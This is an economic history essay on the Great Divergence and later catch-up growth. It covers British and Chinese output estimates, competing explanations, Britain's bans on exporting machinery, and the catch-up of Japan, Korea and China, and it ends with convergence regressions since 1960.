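In 1700 the average person in Britain produced about one and a half times as much as the average person in China. By 1913 the ratio was about nine, and by 1950 it was over fifteen. This was part of what historians call the Great Divergence, in which incomes in north-western Europe and its offshoots grew faster than incomes in the rest of the world. It is the largest lead in output per person on record, so it is a natural place to look for a lead that compounded.

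### Output per person from 1700 to 1950

The table gives output per person in international dollars at 1990 prices. The Chinese figures up to 1840 come from *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, by Broadberry, Guan and Li (2021). The other early figures come from related studies of each country. Most figures from 1870 onwards come from the economist Angus Maddison.

| | 1700 | 1750 | 1800 | 1840 | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 |
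|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1,560 | 1,710 | 2,080 | 2,520 | 3,190 | 4,920 | 6,940 |
| Netherlands | 1,870 | – | – | 2,100 | 2,760 | 4,050 | 6,000 |
| Yangtze delta | 1,800 | 1,270 | 1,140 | 1,050 | – | – | – |
| China | 1,030 | 730 | 650 | 600 | 530 | 550 | 450 |
| India | 620 | 570 | 570 | 560 | 530 | 670 | 620 |
| Japan | 680 | – | 830 | 900 | 1,010 | 1,390 | 1,920 |

Some figures are for nearby years. In the 1840 column, the Netherlands figure is for the 1820s and the India figure is for 1850. The Japan figures are for 1721, 1804, 1846 and 1874.

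Broadberry and colleagues built the Chinese series by combining records of farmland, crop yields, salt, iron and other goods for each decade and working backwards from 1840. In the first version of the study (2018), they set the 1840 level by comparing the prices of seven goods in China and Britain. Chinese output per person was 15% of the British level at the exchange rate implied by silver, but 24% after allowing for lower Chinese prices. Such choices affect every figure in the table. In *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, Bolt and van Zanden examine how much estimates of historical incomes depend on which year's prices are used.

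China had about 138 million people in 1700 and the Netherlands fewer than two million, so the Chinese average is a poor match for a small, rich country. Historians therefore also look at the Yangtze delta, the area around modern Shanghai and then China's richest region. The figures above assume that the delta was always 75% richer than China as a whole, as it was in the 1820s. A separate reconstruction from local records gives broadly similar results, according to *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai, 2025).

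### When the gap opened

The historian Kenneth Pomeranz, whose 2000 book gave the Great Divergence its name, argued that the Yangtze delta was as developed as Britain and the Netherlands as late as 1800. The newer estimates show rough equality only until about 1700. *The divergence over the Great Divergence is narrowing* (Batson, 2017) quotes a post in which Pomeranz acknowledges that this is "materially different" from his claim.

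Other scholars date the divergence earlier or later than 1700. Solar (2021), in *China's GDP*, found that the original Chinese series greatly overstated government spending in some periods. He argued that if the high Chinese income around 1700 is also an error, the gap may date from the sixteenth century. Broadberry and colleagues accepted the correction but kept their date, because it lowered their estimates for 1400–1620 by about 14% but those after 1690 by only 2%.

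Goldstone (2021), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, defends 1800 as the start of the divergence. He points out that British and Dutch growth before then came in short bursts, and that incomes were not much higher than the peaks Italy and China had reached centuries earlier. Broadberry (2020), in a reply of the same title, objects that this overlooks how Britain kept its gains between bursts, whereas other economies grew and then shrank again.

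The disagreement is partly about what counts as divergence. Between 1700 and 1800, output per person rose by a third in Britain and fell by more than a third in the delta, so a relative gap opened even though British growth was not exceptional. Incomes did not rise well beyond earlier peaks until later. GGDC's *The Maddison Project* (2024) also finds that the world economy began to accelerate only after 1820.

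China's decline matters a great deal for the question of compounding because it widened the gap with Britain slightly more than Britain's own growth did. The ratio of British to Chinese output per person rose from 1.5 in 1700 to 4.2 in 1840. It would have reached only 2.4 if Chinese output per person had stayed at its 1700 level, and 2.6 if British output per person had stayed at its 1700 level.

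Britain's lead can hardly have caused the fall in China's output per person between 1700 and 1840. Foreign trade was less than 1% of Chinese output before 1800. China's total output grew by almost three-quarters over the period, but its population tripled and farmland did not keep up. Output per person was also unusually high in 1700, because civil war in the seventeenth century had killed about a quarter of the population and left the survivors with more land each. Between 1840 and 1913, by contrast, British growth accounts for about nine-tenths of the further widening of the gap.

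### Rich and poor countries after 1870

Pritchett extends the comparison to countries without early records by using the ratio of output per person in the richest country to that in the poorest. This ratio rose fivefold between 1870 and 1990, with most of the increase before 1960, when it reached 38.

His assumed minimum of 250 dollars per person in 1870 is plausible. He calculates that people at that income would eat about 1,600 calories a day, a level later recorded almost only during famines and other catastrophes. If income per person in the poorest country was above 250 dollars, the ratio in 1870 was smaller and the later divergence greater.

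The average gap between rich and poorer countries grew much less than the fivefold rise between the extremes. Pritchett finds that the average of 17 rich countries was 2.4 times the average of poorer ones in 1870, 4.2 times in 1960 and 4.5 times in 1990, so the ratio less than doubled. Among the 17, the poorer countries grew faster and the gaps shrank.

Britain's lead in total output was always much smaller than its lead in output per person. Maddison estimates that Britain produced about 1% of world output in 1500, 2% in 1600, 3% in 1700, 5% in 1820 and 9% in 1870. By 1913 its share had slipped to about 8%, while the American share had risen from 2% in 1820 to 19%. The early figures are rough, since Maddison had to guess the output of most of Asia, but even at its peak Britain produced less than a tenth of the world's output and never came close to outproducing the rest of the world combined.

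### Coal, colonies and expensive labour

Broadberry and Zhai divide growth in output per person into the part from more capital, land, schooling and working days per person, and the part from using them more efficiently. British output per person grew by 0.34% a year between the 1690s and the 1830s, and greater efficiency contributed 0.31 percentage points of that. Their measure of efficiency includes gains from new machines, but also from larger markets, better-organised firms and workers leaving farming. The share of English workers in agriculture fell from almost 60% in 1500 to just over 30% in 1800. In China, the share of male workers in agriculture hardly changed between 1734 and 1898.

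Pomeranz argues that Britain pulled ahead because it escaped a shortage of land that held China back. Coal replaced firewood, and plantations in the Americas, most of them worked by slaves, supplied cotton and sugar, so Britain needed less of its own land for fuel, fiber and food. He calculated that replacing Britain's 1830 imports of American cotton with wool would have taken over 23 million acres, more than Britain's cropland and pasture combined. China had coal too, but most of it lay far from the Yangtze delta.

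This account doesn't require increasing returns. Geography and conquest gave Britain fuel and land, and these would have raised output per person whether or not the country was already ahead.

The economic historian Robert Allen emphasises prices instead. British wages were high and coal was cheap, so machines that used energy to save labour paid off in Britain first. He estimated that a spinning jenny in the late eighteenth century earned its owner a return of about 38% a year in England and 2.5% in France, and lost money in India. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider later found that British hand-spinners, mostly women and children, earned much less than Allen had assumed. This weakens his argument about the jenny more than his argument about the steam engine.

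Allen's account involves increasing returns, because engineers improved the machines by building and using them. Early eighteenth-century steam engines burned about 45 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour, while the best engines of the late nineteenth century burned about two.

But the same improvements eventually helped Britain's competitors. If coal cost five times as much in another country, an early engine there would have cost five times as much to fuel as in Britain, and hardly anyone would have bought it. Once engines needed only nine pounds of coal, the fuel bill there fell to what British owners had first paid. On this account, learning by use widened Britain's lead for decades and then made the technology worth adopting almost anywhere.

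### Knowledge, institutions and empire

Joel Mokyr gives more weight to ideas, arguing that regular contact between scientists and skilled craftsmen produced the "useful knowledge" behind the Industrial Revolution. Broadberry and Zhai report some supporting evidence. From the seventeenth century, the number of famous scientists grew faster in Britain than in China. In eighteenth-century England, between 15% and 22% of teenage boys outside farming started an apprenticeship that their families paid for.

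Useful knowledge is the clearest case of increasing returns among these explanations, because ideas are non-rival and mechanics who built one machine learned skills they could use to build the next. It explains Europe's lead over Asia better than Britain's lead over France, since the same books and letters circulated in Britain and France.

Institutions could have widened the gap without any such feedback. The economist Justin Lin argues that China's bureaucracy and its political and ideological unity blocked the growth of experimental science. *Equality and Development* (2025), a study from the World Inequality Lab, credits public spending, labour rights, progressive taxation and democratic participation with making today's richest countries more equal and more prosperous since 1800. It adds that extreme inequality plausibly held back much of Latin America, South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.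 Some of this public spending may be a result of the lead, since richer countries can more easily afford schools and public services. Most of it came in the twentieth century, when the gap was already wide.

An empire won by force could reinforce an economic lead. Naval power won Britain colonies and trade, and taxes on trade helped pay for the navy. Broadberry and Zhai count the resulting new markets and sources of raw materials among the reasons British efficiency rose. But an empire was not enough to produce sustained growth. Spain ruled much of the Americas from the sixteenth century, yet its output per person had no upward trend between 1300 and 1800.

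### Trade, schooling and population

In 2008 the economists Oded Galor and Andrew Mountford proposed that trade between industrial and farming countries made their output per person diverge, even though both gained from it. Suppose trade raises total output by half in each. In the industrial country, factories need skilled workers, so parents have fewer children and keep them in school longer. If the population stays the same, output per person rises by half. In the farming country, trade raises demand for unskilled labour, and families use their gains to raise more children. If the population also grows by half, output per person doesn't rise at all.

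The lead then compounds, because a better-educated workforce improves technology faster, which strengthens the industrial country's advantage in skilled work and leads to more specialisation. In the clustering model the gap opens once and then stops growing, but here it can keep widening for generations.

Galor and Mountford tested the idea on late twentieth-century data and found that more trade went with fewer births and more schooling in rich countries, and with the opposite in poorer ones. The theory fits the nineteenth century less well. By Maddison's figures, Britain's population more than doubled between 1820 and 1913, while India's grew by less than half. China's population tripled while the country traded very little. British birth rates started falling steadily only in the 1870s, so the theory can explain the later part of the divergence better than its beginning.

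### India's lost cotton industry

India was the world's leading exporter of cotton cloth in the early eighteenth century. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that its share of world manufacturing fell from about a quarter in 1750 to 2% in 1900. Many historians blame British rule. Britain banned most printed Indian cottons in 1721 and taxed Indian cloth heavily into the nineteenth century. The colonial government let British cloth into India at low duties, and in 1896 it taxed cloth from Indian mills at 3.5% to cancel out the advantage they got from a 3.5% import duty.

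But British spinners became far more productive. An Indian hand-spinner needed about 50,000 hours to turn 100 pounds of cotton into fine yarn, according to the historian Stanley Chapman. A British spinner needed about 2,000 hours with the machines of 1780, 300 with those of 1795 and 135 with those of 1825. Even if the British spinner earned six times as much per hour, the labour in British yarn cost less than 2% as much as the labour in Indian yarn by 1825, so no ordinary tariff could have saved Indian hand-spinning. The power loom's advantage over hand-weaving was smaller, and many Indian weavers survived by using imported yarn.

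Studies of the timing also give productivity the larger role. Stephen Broadberry and Bishnupriya Gupta found that high British wages encouraged mechanisation and that the cost advantage began to move to Britain in the late eighteenth century, though more expensive raw cotton delayed the full shift until after 1815. David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson attribute India's decline before about 1810 mainly to the break-up of the Mughal Empire, which reduced farm productivity. This raised food prices and therefore the wages that textile producers had to pay. They attribute the decline after 1810 mainly to cheap British goods.

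Colonial policy probably mattered more afterwards. Northern France built a mechanised spinning industry when war and blockade kept British yarn out, but Indians could not set their own tariffs to keep it out. An independent India might have had a large mill industry decades earlier. How much that would have raised incomes is uncertain, since it depends on whether skills from cotton would have spread to other industries.

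The loss of the old industry explains little of the income gap by itself. Most of the fall in India's output per person came before 1800, when Britain still sold little machine-made yarn there. If India's output per person had stayed at its 1700 level until 1850, Britain's lead would have been about 4.1 to one instead of 4.5. If India suffered a much larger loss, it was the growth it might otherwise have had.

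### The same machines, a quarter of the output

*The Spread of the Industrial Revolution* (Clark 2000) explains that the Industrial Revolution came from new knowledge, so it seemed likely to spread quickly. Cotton machinery did spread. Britain opened its first modern spinning mill in 1771. France had one by 1778, the United States by 1791, Russia by 1793 and India by 1817, even though Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1825 and banned most machinery exports until 1842.

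By 1910 mills around the world could buy the same British machines, and many employed British mechanics to install them. In *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?*, Clark (1987) compared wages, prices and staffing in different countries' mills. The table shows manufacturing costs, excluding raw cotton, relative to England's. One column gives costs if workers everywhere had tended as many machines as English workers did, and the last gives costs with actual staffing.

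| | Weekly wage (dollars) | Machines per worker | Cost with English staffing | Cost with actual staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England | 8.80 | 2.97 | 1.59 | 1.25 |
| England | 5.00 | 2.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Germany | 3.80 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Japan | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| India | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| China | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

In 1911 Britain still accounted for 81% of the world's net exports of cotton yarn and cloth, even though Chinese mills paid only about a ninth of the English wage. Britain kept its lead because workers in low-wage countries tended far fewer machines. With as few workers per machine as an English mill, a Chinese mill could have made cloth at roughly half the English cost. A million dollars invested in Shanghai would then have grown to 54 million in twenty years, against 4.7 million in Lancashire.

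Cheap labour seems to explain little of the crowding in the mills. Low wages can make it profitable to hire more people to get more out of each machine, but machines in low-wage countries generally produced no more per hour than English ones. Clark calculated that even if they had produced 15% more, as some did in the 1920s, this would explain only about 15% of the extra workers in China. Mills in low-wage countries also employed more people to remove full spools, though extra workers on that task could not make the machines run faster.

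Clark also rejected differences in management, training and raw cotton as explanations, and concluded that local culture determined how hard or how well people worked. This conclusion is the weakest part of his argument because he reaches it mainly by ruling out alternatives. Japanese mills greatly raised their output per worker over the following decades, so whatever held them back in 1910 was not permanent.

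Clark's figures are much stronger evidence against the view that poor countries stayed poor because they could not get modern technology. These countries could buy it, and their cotton industries did. Machines that arrive late or are little used can hold a country back, but the cotton machines were running, and each worker still produced about a quarter as much as in England. Low efficiency also cancelled most of the benefit of the low wages that should have drawn industry away from Britain. Clark found that economies of scale in cotton were minor, so the size of Britain's industry doesn't explain its long dominance either.

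### How much of the gap came from the lead itself

British growth sped up as the economy grew. Broadberry (2020), in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, puts growth in output per person at 0.19% a year in the first half of the eighteenth century, 0.44% in the second half and 0.74% in the first half of the nineteenth. The growth rate almost quadrupled while total output rose about three and a half times, which is close to what g = kY^e gives when e = 1.

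This acceleration did not continue. Britain's total output was roughly five times as large in 1913 as around 1830, so if the growth rate had kept rising in proportion to output, it would have passed 3% a year. Pritchett's figures show British output per person growing by only 1.08% a year between 1870 and 1960. Self-reinforcement is a plausible explanation for Britain's acceleration between about 1750 and 1850, when engineers were improving machines as they used them and skilled mechanics were becoming more numerous, but it is a poor explanation for the century that followed.

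Britain did not keep its lead. By 1913 the United States had higher output per person and more than twice Britain's total output. If there was a lasting feedback from wealth to growth, it operated across a group of countries that exchanged machines, engineers and capital, and it did not favour the country that had started first. The gap between that group and the rest also reflects China's decline before 1840, land and resources taken by conquest, and institutions that differed for reasons older than the Industrial Revolution. The evidence is not good enough to put a percentage on each cause, but it supports the conclusion that the gap widened greatly over a long period and that self-reinforcement was one of several causes, probably not the main one before 1840.

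## How later countries caught up with earlier leaders

Britain lost its lead in output per person to the United States, whose cotton industry had started by copying British machines. Japan, South Korea and China later gained on the United States, also by adopting technology that richer countries had developed. Many other countries could have used the same technology but did not catch up.

### The advantage of coming second

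In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, Gerschenkron (1962) considered Marx's idea that an advanced country shows a backward one its future only half true. He argued that countries that start late industrialise at a different speed and in a different way. Reviewing the book in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, Fishlow (2003) explains that latecomers could borrow advanced technology and find substitutes for whatever else they lacked. In Germany, large banks supplied the capital for industry. In Russia, which was further behind, the state had to play a larger role. Fishlow objects that Gerschenkron paid little attention to countries that failed, or to the groups competing for control of the state.

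Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, explained the advantage of follower countries by the age of their machines. Suppose machines improve by 2% a year and firms replace them every 20 years. A firm in the leading country buys the newest design each time, so each replacement makes it about 1.5 times as productive. A firm in the follower country last bought a design that was already 20 years old, so switching to the newest one gives it 40 years of progress at once and makes it 2.2 times as productive. It can make this jump only once, so the advantage shrinks as the follower catches up.

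The follower also has to be able to use the new machine. Abramovitz called this social capability, a term he took from Kazushi Ohkawa and Henry Rosovsky's work on Japan. It includes technical education, experience of running large firms, and banks and markets that can finance them. He argued that a country has the best prospects when it is "technologically backward but socially advanced". But he admitted of social capability that "no one knows just what it means or how to measure it". This vagueness is a serious weakness, because one can explain any failure afterwards by saying the country lacked social capability.

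His evidence covers 16 countries between 1870 and 1979. Those with lower output per hour in 1870 almost always grew faster (a rank correlation of −0.97). But all 16 were rich by the end, so the result can't show that poor countries usually catch up. On average, the other 15 countries did not narrow their gap with the United States over the whole period. They fell further behind until about 1950 and then recovered the lost ground.

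### Britain's bans on emigration and machinery exports

Britain tried for more than a century to keep its technology from spreading abroad. *Industrial policy on the frontier* (Kelly and O'Rourke, 2023) traces the policy to 1696, when Parliament restricted exports of stocking frames, which were complex knitting machines. In 1719 it banned skilled workers from emigrating, because France had been recruiting them. Between 1750 and 1785 it banned exports of textile tools, then all textile machinery, along with plans and models of it, and then metalworking technology.

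France kept trying to acquire English technology. John Holker, who was born near Manchester, worked for the French government for decades. *On Early Technology Transfer*, a history published by ERIH, a network of industrial heritage sites, describes how he obtained tools and samples from England and persuaded English workmen to move to France.

Customs officers could not enforce the bans. Exporters hid machine parts among legal goods or paid bribes, and a skilled worker who left his tools behind looked like any other traveller. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, an unsigned summary of research by the historian David Jeremy, says that smugglers also loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) concluded that the policy became increasingly contradictory as well as unenforceable.

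Samuel Slater built his American spinning mill from a design he had memorized before crossing the Atlantic. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, was building textile machines in what is now Belgium by 1799, and his son John later made steam engines there. By Angus Maddison's estimates, Belgium's output per person rose from 77% of Britain's in 1820 to 84% in 1870.

Parliament let artisans leave Britain freely from 1824, though *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence* (Juhász and Steinwender, 2023) gives the date as 1825. Parliament ended the restrictions on machinery exports in 1843, after years of lobbying in which machine builders played a growing part.

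### How the United States and Germany overtook Britain

In the figures Abramovitz used, British output per hour was 14% above the American level in 1870, equal to it in 1890 and 19% below it in 1913. Germany overtook Britain only in total output. Maddison estimates that German output per person rose from 58% of the British level in 1870 to 74% in 1913.

The United States is the best modern example of a large country growing faster because it was large. Abramovitz argues that the most promising technologies of the time suited large-scale production and used a lot of capital and raw materials. America had a large, growing population with similar tastes, and plenty of land and minerals. But its advantage depended on the technology of the period and on trade barriers that kept European firms in smaller markets. After 1945 those barriers fell, Europeans had more experience running large firms,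 and the gap between Europe and the United States narrowed. The two world wars had also widened that gap, for reasons unrelated to American size.

The synthetic dye industry began in Britain, which then lost its lead to Germany. The English chemist William Perkin made the first commercially successful synthetic dye in 1856, and other early discoveries followed in Britain and France. German chemists contributed to this early work because Germany trained more chemists than it could employ, and many worked abroad. German firms began copying the new dyes in the early 1860s. Germany had no coherent national patent law until 1877, so many firms could compete, and only the most efficient survived.

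Germany's 1877 patent law let a firm patent a method of making a dye but not the dye itself. Rivals could sell the same dye if they found another way to make it, so German firms set up research laboratories and hired graduates of publicly funded institutes. British law protected the dye itself, even if the patent holder made none in Britain. Foreigners obtained 600 British patents on coal-tar dyes between 1891 and 1895 and produced none of those dyes in Britain. By 1914 German firms and their foreign subsidiaries made 90% of the world's synthetic dyes.

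Kelly and O'Rourke regard British patent law as harmful in this period. Germany's supply of chemists probably mattered at least as much, since British firms would have needed chemists to use the patents even if they had owned them. Either way, being first gave Britain no lasting advantage, because Germany had organised research better.

### Japan and the translation of technical books

Japan's new government declared in 1868 that it would seek knowledge throughout the world, but the country did not start catching up until much later. In *How did Japan catch-up with the West*, Broadberry, Fukao and Settsu (2025) estimate Japan's output per person as a percentage of the level in the two leading countries.

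| | 1874 | 1890 | 1909 | 1940 | 1955 | 1970 | 1990 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative to Britain | 30 | 29 | 33 | 45 | 35 | 90 | 114 | 96 |
| Relative to the United States | 41 | 34 | 29 | 44 | 25 | 65 | 81 | 73 |

Japan started to gain on Britain after 1890 and on the United States only after the First World War. The Second World War then wiped out most of these gains.

*Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) suggests that language barriers help explain the delay. In 1870, 84% of the world's technical books were in English, French, German or Italian, and Japanese had no words for many of the things they described. An early Japanese cotton mill grew out of an English book that its planner could not read until someone spent a year translating it into Dutch.

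Japan's government set up an Institute of Barbarian Books in the 1850s to produce dictionaries. Its translators built new terms from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew. They formed the word for "telegraph", for example, from the characters for "electric" and "message". A small dictionary appeared in 1862 and a much larger one in 1871. At least 74% of the technical translators whom Juhász and colleagues could identify were government employees. Japan's national library holds 706 technical books in Japanese from before 1880 and 2,823 from before 1890. Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japanese exports until 1883 and around 60% by 1896.

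To test whether the books caused this shift, Juhász and colleagues measured how closely the wording of each industry's manuals matched that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. A close match suggests that the industry had a lot to gain from British technology. Between the early 1880s and about 1910, in Japanese industries whose match was one standard deviation closer, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity grew 1.2 points faster. In the late 1870s, when there were few books to read, the pattern was reversed. Industries with a close match also did better in countries where people spoke one of the four main technical languages than elsewhere.

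The timing counts against slow-moving explanations such as literacy and against the opening to trade in 1858. But Japan also reformed its currency in the early 1880s, and its first large private spinning mill opened in 1883. The mill is harder to rule out as an explanation than the currency reform, because its success could have led investors to favour the same industries that the books helped. Translation was probably necessary in Japan, but it worked alongside new schools, foreign engineers and imported machines.

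### South Korea's heavy-industry drive

In 1973 South Korea's output per person was 17% of the American level. That year, President Park Chung-hee's government began to promote steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. Its main motive was military, because the United States had said that its Asian allies should provide more of their own defence, and South Korea had no arms industry.

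Foreign lenders doubted that a country as poor as Korea could succeed in heavy industry. In 1969 the World Bank blocked an early plan for a steel mill because it thought Korea had no comparative advantage in steel. Korean planners had studied Japan, where the state-owned Yawata steelworks lost money for its first ten years and then became central to the industry. Yawata's successor later helped build and equip Korea's first large modern steelworks, and many other Korean firms licensed Japanese designs.

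Subsidised loans made up half of all domestic credit, and their interest rates were about five percentage points below those of ordinary loans. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) compared the industries that the government chose with other manufacturing industries before, during and after the drive. Output in the chosen industries grew by over 100% more than in the others, and their output per worker rose by over 15% more. The chosen industries kept their gains after the drive ended in 1979, and industries that bought their products also grew. Some of the export success appeared only years later, so an early evaluation would have missed it.

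The government might have picked industries that were about to grow anyway. To guard against this, Lane compared them with the same industries abroad, and the lenders' refusals also make it less likely. A harder problem is that comparing industries can't show how much the drive raised national income. Korea already had fast-growing exports and a well-schooled workforce. Its output per person reached 38% of the American level in 1990 and 63% in 2008, but how much of that rise the drive caused is unknown.

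### China before and after 1978

China received a lot of foreign technology long before it began to catch up. In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help build 156 large industrial projects there and supplied machines, designs and training. The alliance collapsed in 1960, before some plants had received everything they were promised. The economists Michela Giorcelli and Bo Li compared plants that had received different kinds of help because of these accidents of timing. Plants that received both Soviet machines and training performed better for decades, while those that received only machines soon lost their advantage.

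China as a whole did not gain on the leaders. Its output per person was about 5% of the American level in both 1950 and 1978. Between those years, the Great Leap Forward caused a catastrophic famine and the Cultural Revolution disrupted schools and universities, and the gains from better steel plants were too small to offset the damage.

After 1978 the Chinese government let farm households sell part of their crops, allowed private firms and opened coastal zones to foreign investors. Workers moved from farms to factories. Foreign companies brought machines, managers and access to export markets, often through joint ventures with local firms. China's output per person reached 22% of the American level in 2008 and is now about a third.

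### The American share of world output

The American share of world output has fallen since 1950. It should have risen if the largest economy grew faster because of its size. Maddison put the share at 27% in 1950, 22% in 1973 and 19% in 2008, and the International Monetary Fund puts it at about 15% in 2026. These estimates, which adjust for price differences between countries, imply that the American economy grew a little under one percentage point a year more slowly than the world economy.

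Starting in 1950 exaggerates the decline in America's share of world output, because war had damaged most of its competitors. In 1913 its share was 19%. More than half of the fall since 1950 is due to population, since the United States had about 6% of the world's people then and has about 4% now. The rest is due to its output per person, which fell from around 4.5 times the world average to 3.5 times.

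At market exchange rates, the American share of world output fell from roughly 40% in 1960 to 21% in 2011, then recovered to about 26% in 2024, partly because the dollar strengthened. Neither measure shows the United States steadily outgrowing the rest of the world over the whole period. During that time, it traded and shared technology with most of the other large economies.

### Countries that stopped catching up

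The table sets three successes beside three disappointments, using Maddison's estimates of output per person as a percentage of the American level.

| | 1950 | 1973 | 1990 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 20 | 69 | 81 | 73 |
| South Korea | 9 | 17 | 38 | 63 |
| China | 5 | 5 | 8 | 22 |
| Argentina | 52 | 48 | 28 | 35 |
| Brazil | 17 | 23 | 21 | 21 |
| Soviet Union (successor states in 2008) | 30 | 36 | 30 | 25 |

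In 1913 Argentina's output per person was 72% of the American level, higher than that of France or Germany. It had grown rich by exporting grain and meat, and it lost markets when world trade collapsed in the 1930s. From the 1940s its governments protected industries that sold mainly at home. Coups, inflation and debt crises followed. Economists still disagree about which of these contributed most to Argentina's relative decline.

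The Soviet Union bought entire factories from American and European companies around 1930, educated its workers and invested heavily. Its economy grew fast, but official figures made the growth look even faster. Gerschenkron showed in 1951 that they exaggerated the growth of machinery output because they used prices from the 1920s, when machines were scarce. Suppose a country makes 10 machines and 100 tonnes of grain one year, and ten years later makes 100 machines and the same amount of grain. If a machine is worth ten tonnes of grain at the start, output at the early prices rises from the equivalent of 200 tonnes of grain to 1,100, a factor of 5.5. If mass production has cut the price of a machine to one tonne by the end, output at the later prices rises only from 110 tonnes to 200, a factor of 1.8.

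The real gains were still large, but they ended in the 1970s. By then the country had fewer farm workers left to move into industry, and its factory managers had little reason to risk a new method because the state planned their output and rarely let a plant fail.

Brazil followed a common pattern, growing quickly until about 1980 and then losing ground after a debt crisis. *China 2030*, a report by the World Bank and a Chinese government research centre, counted 101 middle-income economies in 1960, of which only 13 had become high-income by 2008. One possible reason, based on Hidalgo and Stojkoski's model, is that newcomers learn simple activities quickly but need many existing skills to make progress in complex ones. The count doesn't prove that countries get stuck at middle incomes in particular, though, because catching up within 48 years is rare from any starting point.

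### What the successes shared

Japan, South Korea and post-1978 China worked hard to obtain foreign knowledge, taught large numbers of people to use it, and moved workers from farms into industry. The Soviet Union did too, but its firms rarely had to compete for foreign customers, who could have compared their goods with the best available elsewhere. Argentina's protected factories also lacked this test. Exporting to demanding markets is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, but with so few cases one can't separate its effect from that of political stability or good relations with the leading country.

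The role of industrial policy, meaning government support for chosen industries, is harder to settle. Lane's results and the growth of French cotton spinning behind Napoleon's blockade suggest that it can work. Japan, however, industrialised while treaties with Western powers still prevented it from setting its own tariffs. *Updated thoughts on industrial policy*, a newsletter essay, points out that Poland, Malaysia, Singapore and Ireland grew by attracting multinational companies rather than by building national champions as Japan and Korea did. Governments also make choices when they take this route, but officials need to know less about which local firms will succeed.

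Studies of industrial policy also tend to concentrate on countries that became rich. Juhász and Steinwender note that many governments tried it in the nineteenth century and that plenty of those countries still have little industry. They consider it an open question how much of the century's industrialisation came from government policy. In a later paper, *Industrial policy in the shadow of conflict*, Kelly and O'Rourke find that such policies sometimes worked and sometimes failed, often because suitable skilled workers were scarce. This fits Abramovitz's idea of social capability better than a general case for or against intervention.

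### What blocking diffusion achieved

France and the United States both had modern spinning mills within 20 years of Britain, so Britain's bans delayed them by no more than that. Jeremy found in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* that market conditions and technical difficulties also determined when the machines reached the Philadelphia region.

Because of the bans, British machine builders lost legal orders, and emigrants such as Cockerill supplied foreign customers instead. Once exports were legal, British firms taught their customers how to use the machines. Large Japanese mills later trained workers mainly from translated catalogues and instructions by Platt Brothers, a Lancashire machine maker. Yet Britain still dominated world cotton exports in 1911, almost 70 years after it legalised machine exports. The efficiency of its mills had protected its position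 better than secrecy had. Competition from countries that were catching up may not have hurt British productivity much either. Abramovitz cites a study by R. C. O. Matthews and others that found no large effect between 1870 and 1913.

Shutting a rival out of markets worked better than hiding knowledge from it. From 1651, the Navigation Acts barred Dutch ships from much of England's trade, and the English navy enforced them. The Dutch share of Europe's merchant fleet fell from 40% in 1670 to 12% in 1780, while Britain's rose from 12% to 26%. But in this case England was the follower blocking the leader, and doing so took several wars.

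Germany dominated the dye industry until the First World War, when other countries could no longer buy from it. Their dependence on a foreign supplier gave their governments a strong reason to build their own industries. The United States seized German patents and licensed them to American firms. Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena found that American inventors subsequently patented about 20% more in the affected fields.

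The longest modern attempt was CoCom, a committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 until 1994. The Soviet Union did fall behind in computers and electronics, but its planning system would probably have held it back anyway. The main alternative suppliers belonged to CoCom, an advantage Britain had lacked. Today's controls on chip exports depend on similar cooperation and cover equipment far harder to smuggle or reproduce than a spinning jenny.

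## What the data on convergence since 1960 show

In 1986 William Baumol reported strong convergence among the same 16 countries that Abramovitz had studied. J. Bradford De Long pointed out in 1988 that the sample consisted of countries that had become rich. Historians had reconstructed long records mainly for countries that are rich today, so a country that was poor in 1870 could enter the sample only if it had caught up, as Japan had.

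De Long instead chose 22 countries that had looked rich in 1870. He dropped Japan from Baumol's list and added Argentina, Chile, East Germany, Ireland, New Zealand, Portugal and Spain. His estimate for income per person was about −0.57, on a scale where −1 means that the starting differences disappeared and 0 means that they lasted. The estimate for Baumol's countries was almost exactly −1. Errors in the 1870 figures could explain much of the convergence that remained in De Long's sample, because if the records understate a country's starting income, they overstate its later growth and make it appear to catch up.

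### How to read the slope

Later studies include as many countries as possible and usually start in 1960, when national income statistics became widely available. The standard regression is

annual growth = a + b × ln(income per person at the start)

If the slope b is negative, poorer countries grew faster on average. This is called unconditional convergence because the equation does not control for schooling, investment or anything else. The logarithm of the relative gap then shrinks by a fraction |b| each year, so it halves in about 0.69/|b| years. Halving the logarithm means taking the square root of the gap, so a relative gap of 16 falls to 4 after one half-life and to 2 after a second.

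The table applies several slopes to a follower that starts with a quarter of the leader's income per person.

| Slope (% a year) | Follower's growth minus leader's at the start | Half-life | Relative gap after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | −0.7 points | none | 5.9 |
| −0.5 | +0.7 points | 139 years | 2.9 |
| −0.7 | +1.0 points | 99 years | 2.7 |
| −2 | +2.8 points | 35 years | 1.7 |

If leads in output per person compounded strongly enough to outweigh copying, the slope would be positive. Lasting differences in schools or government could also make it positive, so a positive slope alone would not show that leads compound.

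### What economists believed in the 1990s

Robert Barro reported in 1991 that, across 98 countries, growth between 1960 and 1985 was almost unrelated to starting income. This fit poorly with Solow's model, in which poorer countries should grow faster than richer ones if they are otherwise similar.

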